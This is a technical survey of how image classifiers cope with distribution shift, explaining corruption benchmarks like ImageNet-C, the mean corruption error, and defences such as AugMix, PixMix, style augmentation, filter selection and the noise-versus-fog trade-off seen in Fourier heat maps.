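# Defences for vision models under distribution shift: augmentation, adversarial training, masked pre-training, restoration and ensembles

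## What goes wrong when test images differ from training images?

In computer vision, distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is used on. A model trained on clear daytime photographs may be used on images taken in fog, at dusk or through a dirty lens. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) gives the medical example of a model trained on images from one hospital, which may do badly on images from another that uses different equipment, although doctors can read both. The mix of images has changed, but the right answer still depends on an image's content in the same way. Statisticians call this covariate shift, and researchers call the unfamiliar inputs out-of-distribution (OOD). The five main families of defence are data augmentation, adversarial training,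 masked image modelling, restoration of the input, and ensembles.

### What training and testing promise

An image classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. It takes an image, stored as a grid of pixel values, and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. Much of the research uses ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Training compares the model's scores with the correct labels, computes a loss (a number that grows as the correct class gets a lower score), and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many rounds the procedure approximates

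$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big],$$

where $x$ is an image, $y$ its label, $\theta$ the parameters, $\ell$ the loss and $D$ the distribution that supplies the training images.

Developers then measure accuracy on images they held back from training. If those images also come from $D$, the result is a good estimate of average accuracy over $D$. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) report in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that with 10,000 test images, the 95% confidence interval extends at most about one percentage point either side of the measured accuracy.

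That precision holds only for $D$. Training lowers an average over $D$ and testing estimates an average over $D$, so images that $D$ never supplies affect neither. The mathematics therefore allows that a model could be right 95% of the time on one distribution and 5% on another. Wang, Ge and colleagues note in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) that generalising from one distribution to another is known to be impossible without some assumption about how the two relate.

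Their example shows why this failure is likely. A person separates tortoises from sea turtles by the shell and the feet. But people mostly photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so the background also predicts the label, and training rewards any cue that does. The model then has trouble with a tortoise in the water. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) cites a starker case, in which experimenters encoded the label of each handwritten digit in the position of a single pixel. Models trained on those images did poorly once the pixel was removed. On this view, perhaps the simplest explanation of fragility is that nothing in ordinary training rewards robustness, though Yin and colleagues add that the problem is far from fully understood.

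### Corruptions, natural shifts and adversarial examples

A common corruption is a non-malicious degradation, such as noise, blur, fog or compression, that leaves the correct label unchanged. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) shows a frog under five strengths of impulse noise, the scattered coloured specks that bit errors can cause, with damage ranging from modest to severe.

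A natural shift comes from collecting different real images and leaving all of them unmodified, while a synthetic shift comes from altering existing images to test robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) make this distinction in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) showed classifiers unedited pictures of an American alligator swimming. The prediction jumped erratically from frame to frame, and the answers included a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. Despite the paper's title, these pictures count as a natural shift here.

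An adversarial example is an image changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model gets it wrong. The best-known one, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), is a photograph of a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon after a change too faint to notice. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints it. To make it, the attacker calculates how the loss responds to each pixel value and moves every value a tiny step in the direction that raises the loss. Each step has almost no effect alone, but an image has so many pixels that together they change the output a lot. Unlike fog, this pattern is tailored to a model.

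The perturbation radius, $\epsilon$ (epsilon), is the largest change allowed when creating an adversarial example, measured in a stated norm. A norm turns a whole pattern of pixel changes, $\delta$, into a single number for its size, and two norms are common.

- The max norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, lets no single pixel value move by more than $\epsilon$.
- The Euclidean norm, $\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon$, caps the square root of the summed squared changes, so an attacker may alter a few values a lot or many values a little.

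Goodfellow and colleagues used a max-norm radius of 0.007, which matched the smallest step in an 8-bit image after the network converted it to real numbers. Taori and colleagues tested max-norm radii of 0.5/255 and 2/255, and Euclidean radii of 0.1 and 0.5. A radius means little without its norm, because the same change can have a very different size under each. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, and moving every value by 2/255 on a scale from 0 to 1 produces a Euclidean length of about 3.

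Robustness to corruptions and robustness to attacks are also measured differently. For a set of corruptions $C$, Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as the model's average accuracy on corrupted images, $\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P_{(x,y)\sim D}(f(c(x))=y)\big]$. Adversarial robustness concerns the worst case, and is ideally the share of images that the model gets right for *every* permitted $\delta$. Researchers can only search for a harmful $\delta$ and may miss one, so robust accuracy, meaning accuracy under a specified attack with a specified radius, can overstate this share.

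### ImageNet-C and its companions

ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced, is the usual yardstick for common corruptions, although Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that most of its effects are no longer unfamiliar to models trained on web-scale data. It takes ImageNet's validation images and applies 15 types of corruption in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot, impulse
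- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog, brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression

Most of these corruption types imitate effects that occur with real cameras. Gaussian noise appears in low light, frost forms on lenses, and pixelation results from enlarging a low-resolution picture. Each type has five severity levels, making 75 corruptions in all. The software varies the effect between images where it can, so each picture gets its own fog cloud, for example. Training on the test corruptions is discouraged, and anyone who does so should declare it. The benchmark supplies four extra types for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

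The same paper introduces CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, which is a dataset of much smaller images in ten classes. It uses 19 corruption types, the 15 above and the four spare ones. Papers often report a simpler score on it. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (Siedel, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), for instance, reports plain accuracy averaged over all 19 types and five severities. One of its networks has a clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered test images from the same source as the training data) of 96.6% and averages 87.1% on corrupted images.

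Papers often evaluate ImageNet models on four other test sets, all of which contain images collected without adding synthetic effects.

- ImageNet-V2 holds 10,000 new photographs that Recht and colleagues gathered by repeating ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could; accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, though a later re-analysis that corrected for statistical bias put the drop at 3.6%.
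- ImageNet-A holds 7,500 photographs that Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues kept because a standard network, ResNet-50, got them wrong. A different network, DenseNet-121, managed about 2% on them.
- ImageNet-Sketch, from the paper with the turtle example, holds 50,000 sketch-like images, 50 for each ImageNet class.
- ImageNet-R holds 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes; in Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), *The Many Faces of Robustness*, ResNet-50's error rises from 7.9% on ordinary images of those classes to 63.9% on the renditions.

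### The mean corruption error, and what it hides

Corruptions differ in difficulty. Fog often hides an object more than a change of brightness does, so a raw average of errors would mostly reflect the hardest effects. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of a fixed reference model, AlexNet, an early deep network. Write $e_{c,s}(f)$ for the error of model $f$ on corruption type $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is then

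$$\mathrm{CE}_c(f) = \frac{e_{c,1}(f) + e_{c,2}(f) + \cdots + e_{c,5}(f)}{e_{c,1}(\text{AlexNet}) + e_{c,2}(\text{AlexNet}) + \cdots + e_{c,5}(\text{AlexNet})}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE}(f) = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c(f) .$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) averages the corruption errors for the 15 corruption types, and lower is better. Suppose a model's error rates on one type, from mildest to most severe, are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70%, and those of AlexNet, the reference model, are 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95%. The sums are 250 and 395, so the corruption error is 250/395, or 63%. This figure is the model's error as a share of AlexNet's, while the model misclassifies 50% of the images on average. AlexNet scores 100% on every type by definition, and a weaker model can score higher.

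The average over corruption types can hide large differences between them. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, but its corruption errors range from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted-glass blur. In the same results, a version of VGG-19 has a lower mCE than the smaller ResNet-18 (81.6% against 84.7%) but a higher error on pixelation (85% against 80%). ResNet-18 is therefore the better choice of the two for enlarged low-resolution pictures, despite its worse average.

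Part of the problem is that mean corruption error (mCE) weights all corruptions equally, even those a system will never encounter, such as snow for an indoor camera. Equal weighting also lets gains on some corruptions offset losses on others. For example, if a defence cut the three noise errors by 20 points each but raised the fog and contrast errors by 10 points each, its mCE would improve by 2.7 points even though it performed worse in fog.

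A model's mCE can also improve simply because the model is more accurate on clean images. To separate the two effects, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract each model's clean error before dividing, which leaves only the extra error that the corruption causes. ResNet-50 scores 105.0% on this relative measure, so corruption adds slightly more error to it than to AlexNet, even though ResNet-50 has the better mCE.

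### Spatial frequency

Yin and colleagues found the trade-off between robustness to noise and robustness to fog in two standard training methods, and traced much of it to spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness varies across an image. Spatial frequency is high in fur, grain and sharp edges, and low in clear sky, soft shadows and haze.

The Fourier transform makes this exact by rewriting an image as a sum of regular waves. For an image $X$ with $M$ rows and $N$ columns of pixels, the coefficient

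$$\mathcal{F}(X)[u,v] = \sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} X[m,n]\, e^{-2\pi i\,(um/M + vn/N)}$$

measures how strongly the image contains a wave that repeats $u$ times down the picture and $v$ times across it. (Past the halfway point the coefficients mirror earlier ones.) A row of four pixels is enough to see it work. Let their brightness be 9, 1, 9, 1. The coefficients for zero, one and two cycles are 20, 0 and 16: an overall brightness level plus the fastest alternation that four pixels can hold. Three kinds of damage then leave three different marks.

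| Change to the row | New pixels | Zero cycles | One cycle | Two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9, 1, 9, 1 | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Even haze: add 2 everywhere | 11, 3, 11, 3 | 28 | 0 | 16 |
| Blur: average each pixel with its neighbour | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| One speck of noise: add 1 to the first pixel | 10, 1, 9, 1 | 21 | 1 | 17 |

Haze changes only the lowest frequency, blur wipes out the highest, and a speck of noise adds the same amount to all of them.

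Real images behave in much the same way. Yin and colleagues subtracted each CIFAR-10 validation image from its corrupted version, took the Fourier transform of the difference, and averaged over the images. Gaussian noise spreads evenly over the frequencies, while fog and contrast changes concentrate in the low ones. Many blurs remove or alter high-frequency content, especially edges, as *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) also notes. Natural photographs have most of their energy in low frequencies, so "high-frequency corruption" is a relative term for a change with a larger share of its energy in fine detail than an ordinary photograph has.

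Classifiers can use both coarse and fine image detail. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet models on heavily filtered images. Accuracy was above 30% when only coarse blobs of colour remained, and above 50% when only fine detail remained, which people can barely see. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. A model that relies on fine detail loses part of its evidence when blur removes that detail or noise obscures it.

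### Where each defence intervenes

Each family of defences acts at a different point between the training set and the final answer. Data augmentation changes the training data by including altered copies of the images, such as noisy, recoloured or restyled ones. Adversarial training changes the training objective. At each step it alters the examples to raise the model's loss, then trains on the result. In the notation above, it replaces the loss on $x$ with the largest loss that an attack can find within the radius, $\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)$.

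Masked image modelling pre-trains a model to predict hidden parts of an image from the visible parts before it learns the final task. Restoration leaves the classifier unchanged and processes a degraded image at test time to bring it closer to a clean one. Restoration intended to remove an adversarial perturbation is called purification. An ensemble combines the predictions of several models into one, most simply by averaging their scores.

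## How does data augmentation build robustness, and to which corruptions?

In the simplest form of data augmentation, a random alteration $A$ turns the image $x$ into $A(x)$ at each training step while the label $y$ stays the same, so training approximates

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[\ell(f_\theta(A(x)),\,y)\big].$$

Suppose $A$ rotates every photograph by a random angle. A vertical edge is then vertical in some copies of a picture and slanted in others, but the label stays the same, so relying on the edge's direction raises the loss. Cues that rotation doesn't change still predict the label, so the parameter updates make the model rely more on them, and it gradually learns to ignore rotation.

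As in ordinary training, the formula counts errors only on the images in its average, which here exclude those that other alterations produce. A network can do well on one distortion just by learning to compensate for the traces it leaves. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) cites experiments in which networks trained on some blurs failed on other blurs, or on the same blur with different settings. Networks trained on shifted images can still change their answer when a picture moves by a single pixel. In the ImageNet tests in *AugMix*, training with patches of uniform noise cut the corruption error by 12 points on each of the three noise types but left the fog error at 75%.

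### AugMix

AugMix counters this narrowness with variety. For each training image it builds an altered copy in four steps.

1. It samples three chains of operations. Each chain has one to three operations, such as rotating, shifting or posterising (reducing the number of brightness levels), and most operations have a random strength.
2. It applies each chain separately to the original image, which gives three altered images.
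3. It draws three random weights that add up to 1 and averages the altered images pixel by pixel.
4. It draws one more random weight, $m$, and blends the average with the original.

In symbols,

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x), \qquad (w_1,w_2,w_3)\sim\text{Dirichlet}(1,1,1),\quad m\sim\text{Beta}(1,1).$$

With these settings, every set of weights is equally likely. If the three chains turn a pixel of brightness 100 into 40, 160 and 100, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give an average of 88. Blending this with the original pixel at $m = 0.6$ gives 95.2. Averaging and blending keep the image recognisable, whereas a single long chain would also produce variety but would soon degrade the image until the label no longer fits.

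AugMix makes two such copies of each image and adds a consistency loss. Let $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the class probabilities that the model gives to the original and the two copies, and let $M = (p_0+p_1+p_2)/3$ be their average. The training loss is then

$$\ell(p_0, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_0;p_1;p_2), \qquad \mathrm{JS} = \tfrac13\big(\mathrm{KL}[p_0\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_1\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_2\|M]\big).$$

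Here $\mathrm{KL}[p\|M]=\sum_k p(k)\log\frac{p(k)}{M(k)}$ measures how far one prediction lies from the average, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, JS, is zero when the three predictions agree and is at most $\log 3$, or about 1.10. Suppose a model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.6 and 0.3 on the copies, with the rest going to "cat". The average probability of "dog" is 0.6, the three KL terms are 0.226, 0 and 0.184, and their mean, the divergence, is 0.137. The label $y$ enters the loss only through the original image, so the copies only train the model to keep its prediction the same.

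An ablation, which removes parts of a method one by one, shows how much each part contributes. On CIFAR-10-C, a standard Wide ResNet had an error of 26.9%. Applying one random chain per image reduced this to 17.0%, and adding the consistency loss reduced it further to 14.7%. Mixing without the consistency loss gave 13.1%, and the full method, which uses both, gave 11.2%. Most of the gain came from random variety, which also takes the least compute. The consistency loss takes the most because the network has to process three images instead of one.

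Hendrycks and colleagues left noise, blur, contrast, brightness, colour and sharpness changes out of AugMix's operations so that ImageNet-C would test unfamiliar effects, though an operation can still resemble a test corruption that has a different name. With a ResNet-50, AugMix lowered the mCE from 80.6% to 68.4% and the clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. Corruption error fell for all 15 corruption types, but unevenly. The drop was 21 points for contrast, 18 for motion blur and 14 or 15 for the noises, but only 8 for fog and pixelation and 7 for brightness. AutoAugment, an older method that searches for the best operations, did better than AugMix on fog, pixelation and brightness, most clearly on pixelation, where its error was 57% against AugMix's 69%.

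### PixMix, DeepAugment and style augmentation

AugMix mixes an image only with versions of itself, whereas PixMix (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) also mixes in other pictures. Its collection contains 14,230 fractals from an art website and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are synthetic images that strongly activate particular units in a network. PixMix starts from the clean image or, half the time, from an altered copy, and then runs zero to four mixing rounds. Each round combines the current result with either a newly altered copy of the image or a picture from the collection, using weighted addition or weighted multiplication. The label remains that of the original photograph.

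PixMix mixes fractals into training images because they have contours, junctions and repeated patterns, as real scenes do, whereas random noise is unpredictable but has no organisation. It needs no consistency loss and makes about two alterations per image on average, against up to nine for AugMix. Hendrycks and colleagues report an ImageNet-C mCE of 65.8% with a ResNet-50, against 78.2% for standard training and 71.0% for AugMix without its consistency loss. Clean error fell from 23.9% to 22.6%.

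Tests of PixMix with other picture collections suggest that the mixing procedure matters more than the fractals. On CIFAR-100-C, standard training had an error of 50.0% and PixMix 30.5%. Replacing the collection with ordinary photographs gave 34.5%, and the worst substitute, abstract images from an image generator, gave 37.3%, so every substitute kept well over half of the improvement. These gains do not extend to adversarial attacks. At a max-norm radius of 2/255, every ImageNet model tested in the study fell to zero accuracy.

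*The Many Faces of Robustness* introduced DeepAugment, which replaces hand-written operations with a neural network. It passes each image through an image-to-image network and perturbs that network's internal features, so the output images have varied distortions.

Style augmentation repaints a photograph in the manner of another picture, usually a painting. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, use a version that works on features. An encoder network turns the photograph and the painting into feature maps $c$ and $s$. For each channel of the maps, the method then computes

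$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(c,s)=\sigma(s)\,\frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(c)}+\mu(s),$$

where $\mu$ is the channel's mean and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. The photograph keeps its spatial layout but takes on the painting's feature statistics, and a decoder network turns the result back into an image. Because the textures are now random, only shapes still predict the label.

In the AugMix paper's tests, training on original and stylised images together lowered the ImageNet-C mCE from 80.6% to 73.3% but raised clean error from 23.9% to 27.2%. Adding AugMix lowered the mCE to 64.9% and clean error to 25.2%.

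### The flat-minima account

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) proposes a general explanation, based on the model's parameters, for why training on images mixed with fractals should help a model cope with an apparently unrelated corruption such as frost. The loss can be thought of as a landscape over all possible parameter values, and training ends at a low point called a minimum. The minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the parameters change slightly, and sharp if the loss climbs quickly.

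Their argument has three steps. First, a small change $\delta$ to the image alters the output much as some small change $\Delta$ to the parameters would. To first order, the two changes have the same effect when $J_x\delta = J_\theta\Delta$, where the matrices $J_x$ and $J_\theta$ contain the output's derivatives with respect to the pixels and parameters.

The second step needs an assumption about the augmentation. Let $P_A(\tilde x\,|\,x)$ be the probability density with which it turns $x$ into $\tilde x$. The density must be nonzero everywhere near the original:

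$$P_A(\tilde x\,|\,x) > 0 \quad\text{for all } \|\tilde x - x\|\le\gamma_A, \text{ with } \gamma_A>0.$$

A model that fits all the augmented images then has a low loss throughout a ball of images with radius $\gamma_A$. By the first step, it also has a low loss throughout a ball of parameter values, so its minimum is flat. The parameter ball can be much smaller than the image ball. Yoo and Yoon's formula gives it a radius of about 1/260 of $\gamma_A$ for the values they measured on CIFAR-100.

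The third step uses an earlier result that connects flat minima to error on a shifted distribution $T$. That error is at most the training error on augmented images, plus $\tfrac12\mathrm{Div}(D,T)$, plus a term that shrinks as $\gamma_A$ grows. $\mathrm{Div}(D,T)$ measures how much the training distribution $D$ differs from the test distribution $T$, and no augmentation changes it. If a simple detector could nearly always tell corrupted images from clean ones, as seems likely for heavy noise, $\tfrac12\mathrm{Div}(D,T)$ would be close to 1 and the bound would allow an error rate of 100%. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect some benefit from augmentation but cannot predict its size.

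To test the account, Yoo and Yoon measured how many augmented images were close to their originals. They compared standard training with AugMix, PixMix, DeepAugment, style augmentation and RandAugment, which applies random operations at one tuned strength. They used Wide ResNets for CIFAR and ResNet-18s for ImageNet and the smaller tinyImageNet. They tested the networks on common corruptions, adversarial attacks, and PACS and OfficeHome, two datasets used to test whether a classifier still works on different kinds of image, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. The corruption scores below are average errors, not divided by AlexNet's.

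| | Standard | AugMix | RandAugment | PixMix | DeepAugment | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 copies within distance 0.5 (%) | – | 9.93 | 3.78 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10-C error (%) | 30.5 | 15.2 | 19.7 | 10.6 | 31.9 | 30.5 |
| CIFAR-100-C error (%) | 59.1 | 42.6 | 46.6 | 35.1 | 62.3 | 70.9 |
| tinyImageNet-C error (%) | 74.6 | 63.5 | 67.0 | 61.5 | 62.5 | 79.3 |
| ImageNet-C error (%) | 69.4 | 69.3 | 66.9 | 61.5 | 56.7 | 75.5 |
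| CIFAR-100 error under attack, Euclidean radius 0.5 (%) | 98.7 | 92.8 | 95.9 | 90.1 | 98.4 | 99.7 |
| PACS accuracy (%) | 79.8 | 82.1 | 83.4 | 79.5 | 64.4 | 83.7 |
| OfficeHome accuracy (%) | 68.2 | 68.5 | 67.4 | 63.7 | 44.7 | 64.5 |

Yoo and Yoon also report errors on a second set of CIFAR corruptions, but those results deserve little weight because the standard CIFAR-100 network's error there is 18%, lower than its 35% error on clean images.

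The theory holds at a coarse level. On CIFAR, the three methods that produce at least some close copies all reduce corruption error, and the two that produce almost none do not. The best evidence is DeepAugment, which fails on CIFAR but has the lowest corruption error of all the methods on ImageNet, where it produces about as many close copies as AugMix.

In Yoo and Yoon's own table, denser coverage does not consistently bring larger gains, although they also claim that it does. AugMix puts about 80 times as many CIFAR-100 copies within distance 0.5 as PixMix, yet PixMix beats it on all four corruption benchmarks. On ImageNet, AugMix and DeepAugment have nearly equal density, but AugMix improves on standard training by 0.03 points and DeepAugment by 12.7. Training with DeepAugment and style augmentation together, which should leave the neighbourhood empty, gives a CIFAR-100-C error of 53.5%,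 more than five points lower than standard training.

Distance is also an imperfect test of the assumption, which requires coverage in every direction around the image. Counting close copies doesn't show which directions they cover. A few random choices determine each AugMix copy, so the copies probably lie on low-dimensional surfaces that leave most of the space of images empty.

Flatness, the middle step in the argument, tracks corruption error somewhat better. One of the paper's measures averages the loss over small random changes to the parameters. On CIFAR-100, PixMix is the flattest by this measure (1.40), style augmentation is the sharpest (3.39), and standard training is in between (2.37), which is close to the ranking by corruption error. The pattern does not hold on ImageNet, where DeepAugment's minimum is slightly less flat than that of standard training (0.44 against 0.36) even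 though its corruption error is far lower.

The finding that style augmentation alone gives no gain in robustness holds for the corruption benchmarks in the table, but style augmentation has the best score on PACS. On CIFAR-100, it cut clean accuracy from 64.8% to 38.8%. Corruption lowered the stylised network's accuracy by about 10 further points, against 24 for the standard network. This smaller drop doesn't prove robustness, since a poor classifier has less accuracy to lose, but it does show that the stylised network's main problem was learning the task poorly, even before corruption. By contrast, Siedel and colleagues found on the same dataset that adding only style transfer raised accuracy from 77.4% to 78.9% on clean images and from 48.8% to 62.3% on corrupted ones. They stylised only some of the images, which kept ordinary textures in the training set and may explain much of the difference.

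### Stylised synthetic images

That experiment was part of a larger method that adds artificial training data. Siedel and colleagues start with a million labelled images made by a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Such images tend to have convincing shapes but slightly wrong textures, which limits their value for training. The method aims to replace the faulty textures while keeping the shapes.

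In each training epoch, about half the images are synthetic and half are original. The method uses 1,000 paintings to restyle a share of each group, usually a larger share of the synthetic images. It then applies TrivialAugment, which chooses at random among the usual augmentation operations. Restyling makes the synthetic images much less realistic by the standard measure, but at one setting on CIFAR-100, accuracy on clean and corrupted images peaked when the method restyled 40% to 50% of the synthetic images.

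The generated images improved accuracy less on CIFAR-100 than on TinyImageNet, which has more complex images. On CIFAR-100, style transfer plus TrivialAugment already reached 82.1% accuracy on clean images and 70.1% on corrupted ones, and adding the generated images raised these figures only to 82.4% and 71.6%. On TinyImageNet, adding them raised accuracy by 5.0 points on clean images and 3.6 points on corrupted ones.

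The next table gives clean accuracy and then average accuracy over the 15 standard corruptions, for the same kind of Wide ResNet. NoisyMix, which previously led the CIFAR benchmarks, combines AugMix and its consistency loss with noisy blends of different training images.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | TinyImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.6 / 71.6 | 77.4 / 48.1 | 62.0 / 24.7 |
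| AugMix | 95.8 / 86.6 | 78.8 / 63.0 | 62.4 / 36.1 |
| NoisyMix, 600 epochs | 96.9 / 92.8 | 81.8 / 72.8 | 67.8 / 41.3 |
| Stylised synthetic, 600 epochs | 97.0 / 93.5 | 83.1 / 74.9 | 74.7 / 50.2 |

Newer methods have surpassed AugMix's 2019 results on these benchmarks, although NoisyMix still uses AugMix as a component. The new method's lead over NoisyMix on the CIFAR sets is small and depends on long training and two additions, erasing random patches and adding noise. With a shorter schedule and neither addition, it trailed NoisyMix by about one point on each set. Its lead of almost nine points on TinyImageNet is much more convincing. The method also slows training. An epoch on CIFAR-100 takes 48 seconds with style transfer and TrivialAugment, compared with 18 seconds for standard training. Adding the popular techniques Mixup and CutMix, which blend or splice different training images and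 their labels, lowered the method's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images by 2.5 points.

### Selecting robust filters

All these methods alter images and leave it to training to find features that survive. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, intervene inside the network. They follow each computational pathway, meaning the calculation that leads from the image to one feature, and compare its output on a clean image $x$ and a corrupted version $h(x)$. A pathway $P$ counts as robust if

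$$\frac{\|P(x)-P(h(x))\|}{\|x-h(x)\|}$$

is small on average, so that a given change in the image causes little change in the feature.

In a ResNet-18, the share of robust features decreased with depth. The researchers then split the first layer's pathways into a more robust and a less robust half, switched off one half at a time, and refitted a simple classifier on clean images. Corruption reduced accuracy less when the more robust half remained. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the pathways directly.

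Suppress and Diversify applies this early in training. Over a few epochs, it scores the filters in the network's first stage, mainly by how similar their outputs are on clean and corrupted images, and stores the best set. It then replaces the less robust half of that set with shuffled, flipped or transposed copies of the more robust half, and ordinary training continues. The selection adds about 0.01% to the time of each epoch in which it runs, and nothing at test time.

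For a ResNet-50, the ImageNet-C mCE fell from 76.7% to 72.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 75.7% to 74.5%. Adding the method to AugMix augmentation also reduced mCE, from 72.8% to 68.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 76.2% to 74.9%. AugMix alone improved mCE over standard training by 3.9 points here, compared with 12.2 points in its original paper. Training details differ so much between papers that scores can be safely compared only within the same paper.

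Yang and colleagues acknowledge a consistent loss of clean accuracy, though a few of their networks did not show it. The gains are also smaller outside convolutional networks. On a 100-class version of ImageNet-C, a small vision transformer improved by only 0.1 points.

Newer networks and training recipes have improved ImageNet-C scores more than this. In the same tests, a ResNet-50 trained with stronger augmentation and optimisation had an mCE of 66.5% before filter selection and 61.5% after it. ConvNeXt-base, a more recent convolutional network, started with an mCE of 53.6% and a clean accuracy of 84.0%. Suppress and Diversify lowered the mCE to 50.7% and the clean accuracy to 82.9%.

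## Why does robustness to noise often cost accuracy in fog, and can frequency-domain augmentation fix it?

Two errors of the same size can affect a network very differently. In a row of four pixels, one error might add +1, −1, +1, −1, while another adds +1 to every pixel. If the network first replaces each pixel with the average of itself and the next one, wrapping round at the end of the row, each +1 in the alternating error cancels a −1 and the error disappears. The constant error remains +1 at every pixel.

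Noise has equal strength at all frequencies, so averaging neighbouring pixels removes a large part of it, but not all. The average of four independent errors is typically half as big as a single one. Fog and contrast changes lie mostly in the low frequencies, which averaging barely affects. Averaging also flattens details such as stripes, so the network can't use them when fog alters the overall brightness. Relying on coarse brightness patterns therefore makes a network more robust to noise but more vulnerable to fog.

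### Fourier heat maps

Yin and colleagues looked for this pattern in three Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10: one with standard training, one trained on images with added Gaussian noise, and one with adversarial training. The noise had a standard deviation that varied at random between 0 and 0.1, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

Their main tool, the Fourier heat map, shows how much error each frequency can cause. It takes four steps.

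1. Take a wave $U_{i,j}$, a striped pattern with a single frequency and direction, scaled so that its Euclidean norm is 1.
2. Add it to each colour channel of a test image, which gives $\tilde X_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$. Here $v$ sets the strength, and $r$ is +1 or −1 at random for each channel.
3. Measure the network's error over many images that carry the same wave.
4. Use that error to colour cell $(i,j)$ of a grid that has the lowest frequencies in its centre, and repeat for every other wave.

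The CIFAR-10 experiment used 1,000 test images and a strength $v$ of 4, which gives a root-mean-square change of about 0.125 in pixel value across a 32 by 32 pixel image.

The standard network was highly sensitive to waves at all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training both made the network far more robust at high frequencies, but they shrank the small patch of low error at the centre of the map, where the frequencies are lowest. When random noise was confined to the lowest frequency band, the standard network's error rate was less than half that of either the noise-trained or the adversarially trained network.

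The next table gives accuracy on some of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, averaged over the five severities. It also includes a network with a low-pass filter in front of it, which removes high frequencies from every image, and another trained with AutoAugment.

| | Standard | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | Low-pass filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (%) | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
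| Shot noise (%) | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 74.5 | 78.3 |
| Impulse noise (%) | 54.3 | 83.1 | 68.8 | 60.0 | 85.6 |
| Glass blur (%) | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 87.7 | 76.2 |
| Motion blur (%) | 80.8 | 77.2 | 80.5 | 86.1 | 84.9 |
| Pixelation (%) | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 91.6 | 70.7 |
| Fog (%) | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 81.9 | 94.6 |
| Contrast (%) | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 69.2 | 95.3 |
| Average over 15 corruptions (%) | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 86.1 |
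| mCE, standard network = 100 | 100 | 98 | 108 | 89 | 64 |

Training with noise raised accuracy by 25 points on shot noise but lowered it by 18 in fog and 25 under contrast changes. Average accuracy rose by almost six points, yet mCE barely changed. Yin and colleagues calculate mCE by dividing by the standard network's errors instead of AlexNet's. The standard network's error rate in fog was only 10%, so nearly tripling it raises mCE substantially. For the same reason, adversarial training has better average accuracy than standard training but a worse mCE.

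The trade-off also appears at ImageNet scale. Stronger noise training raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 69.6%, but lowered it from 57.2% to 47.4% in fog and from 44.5% to 35.8% under contrast changes.

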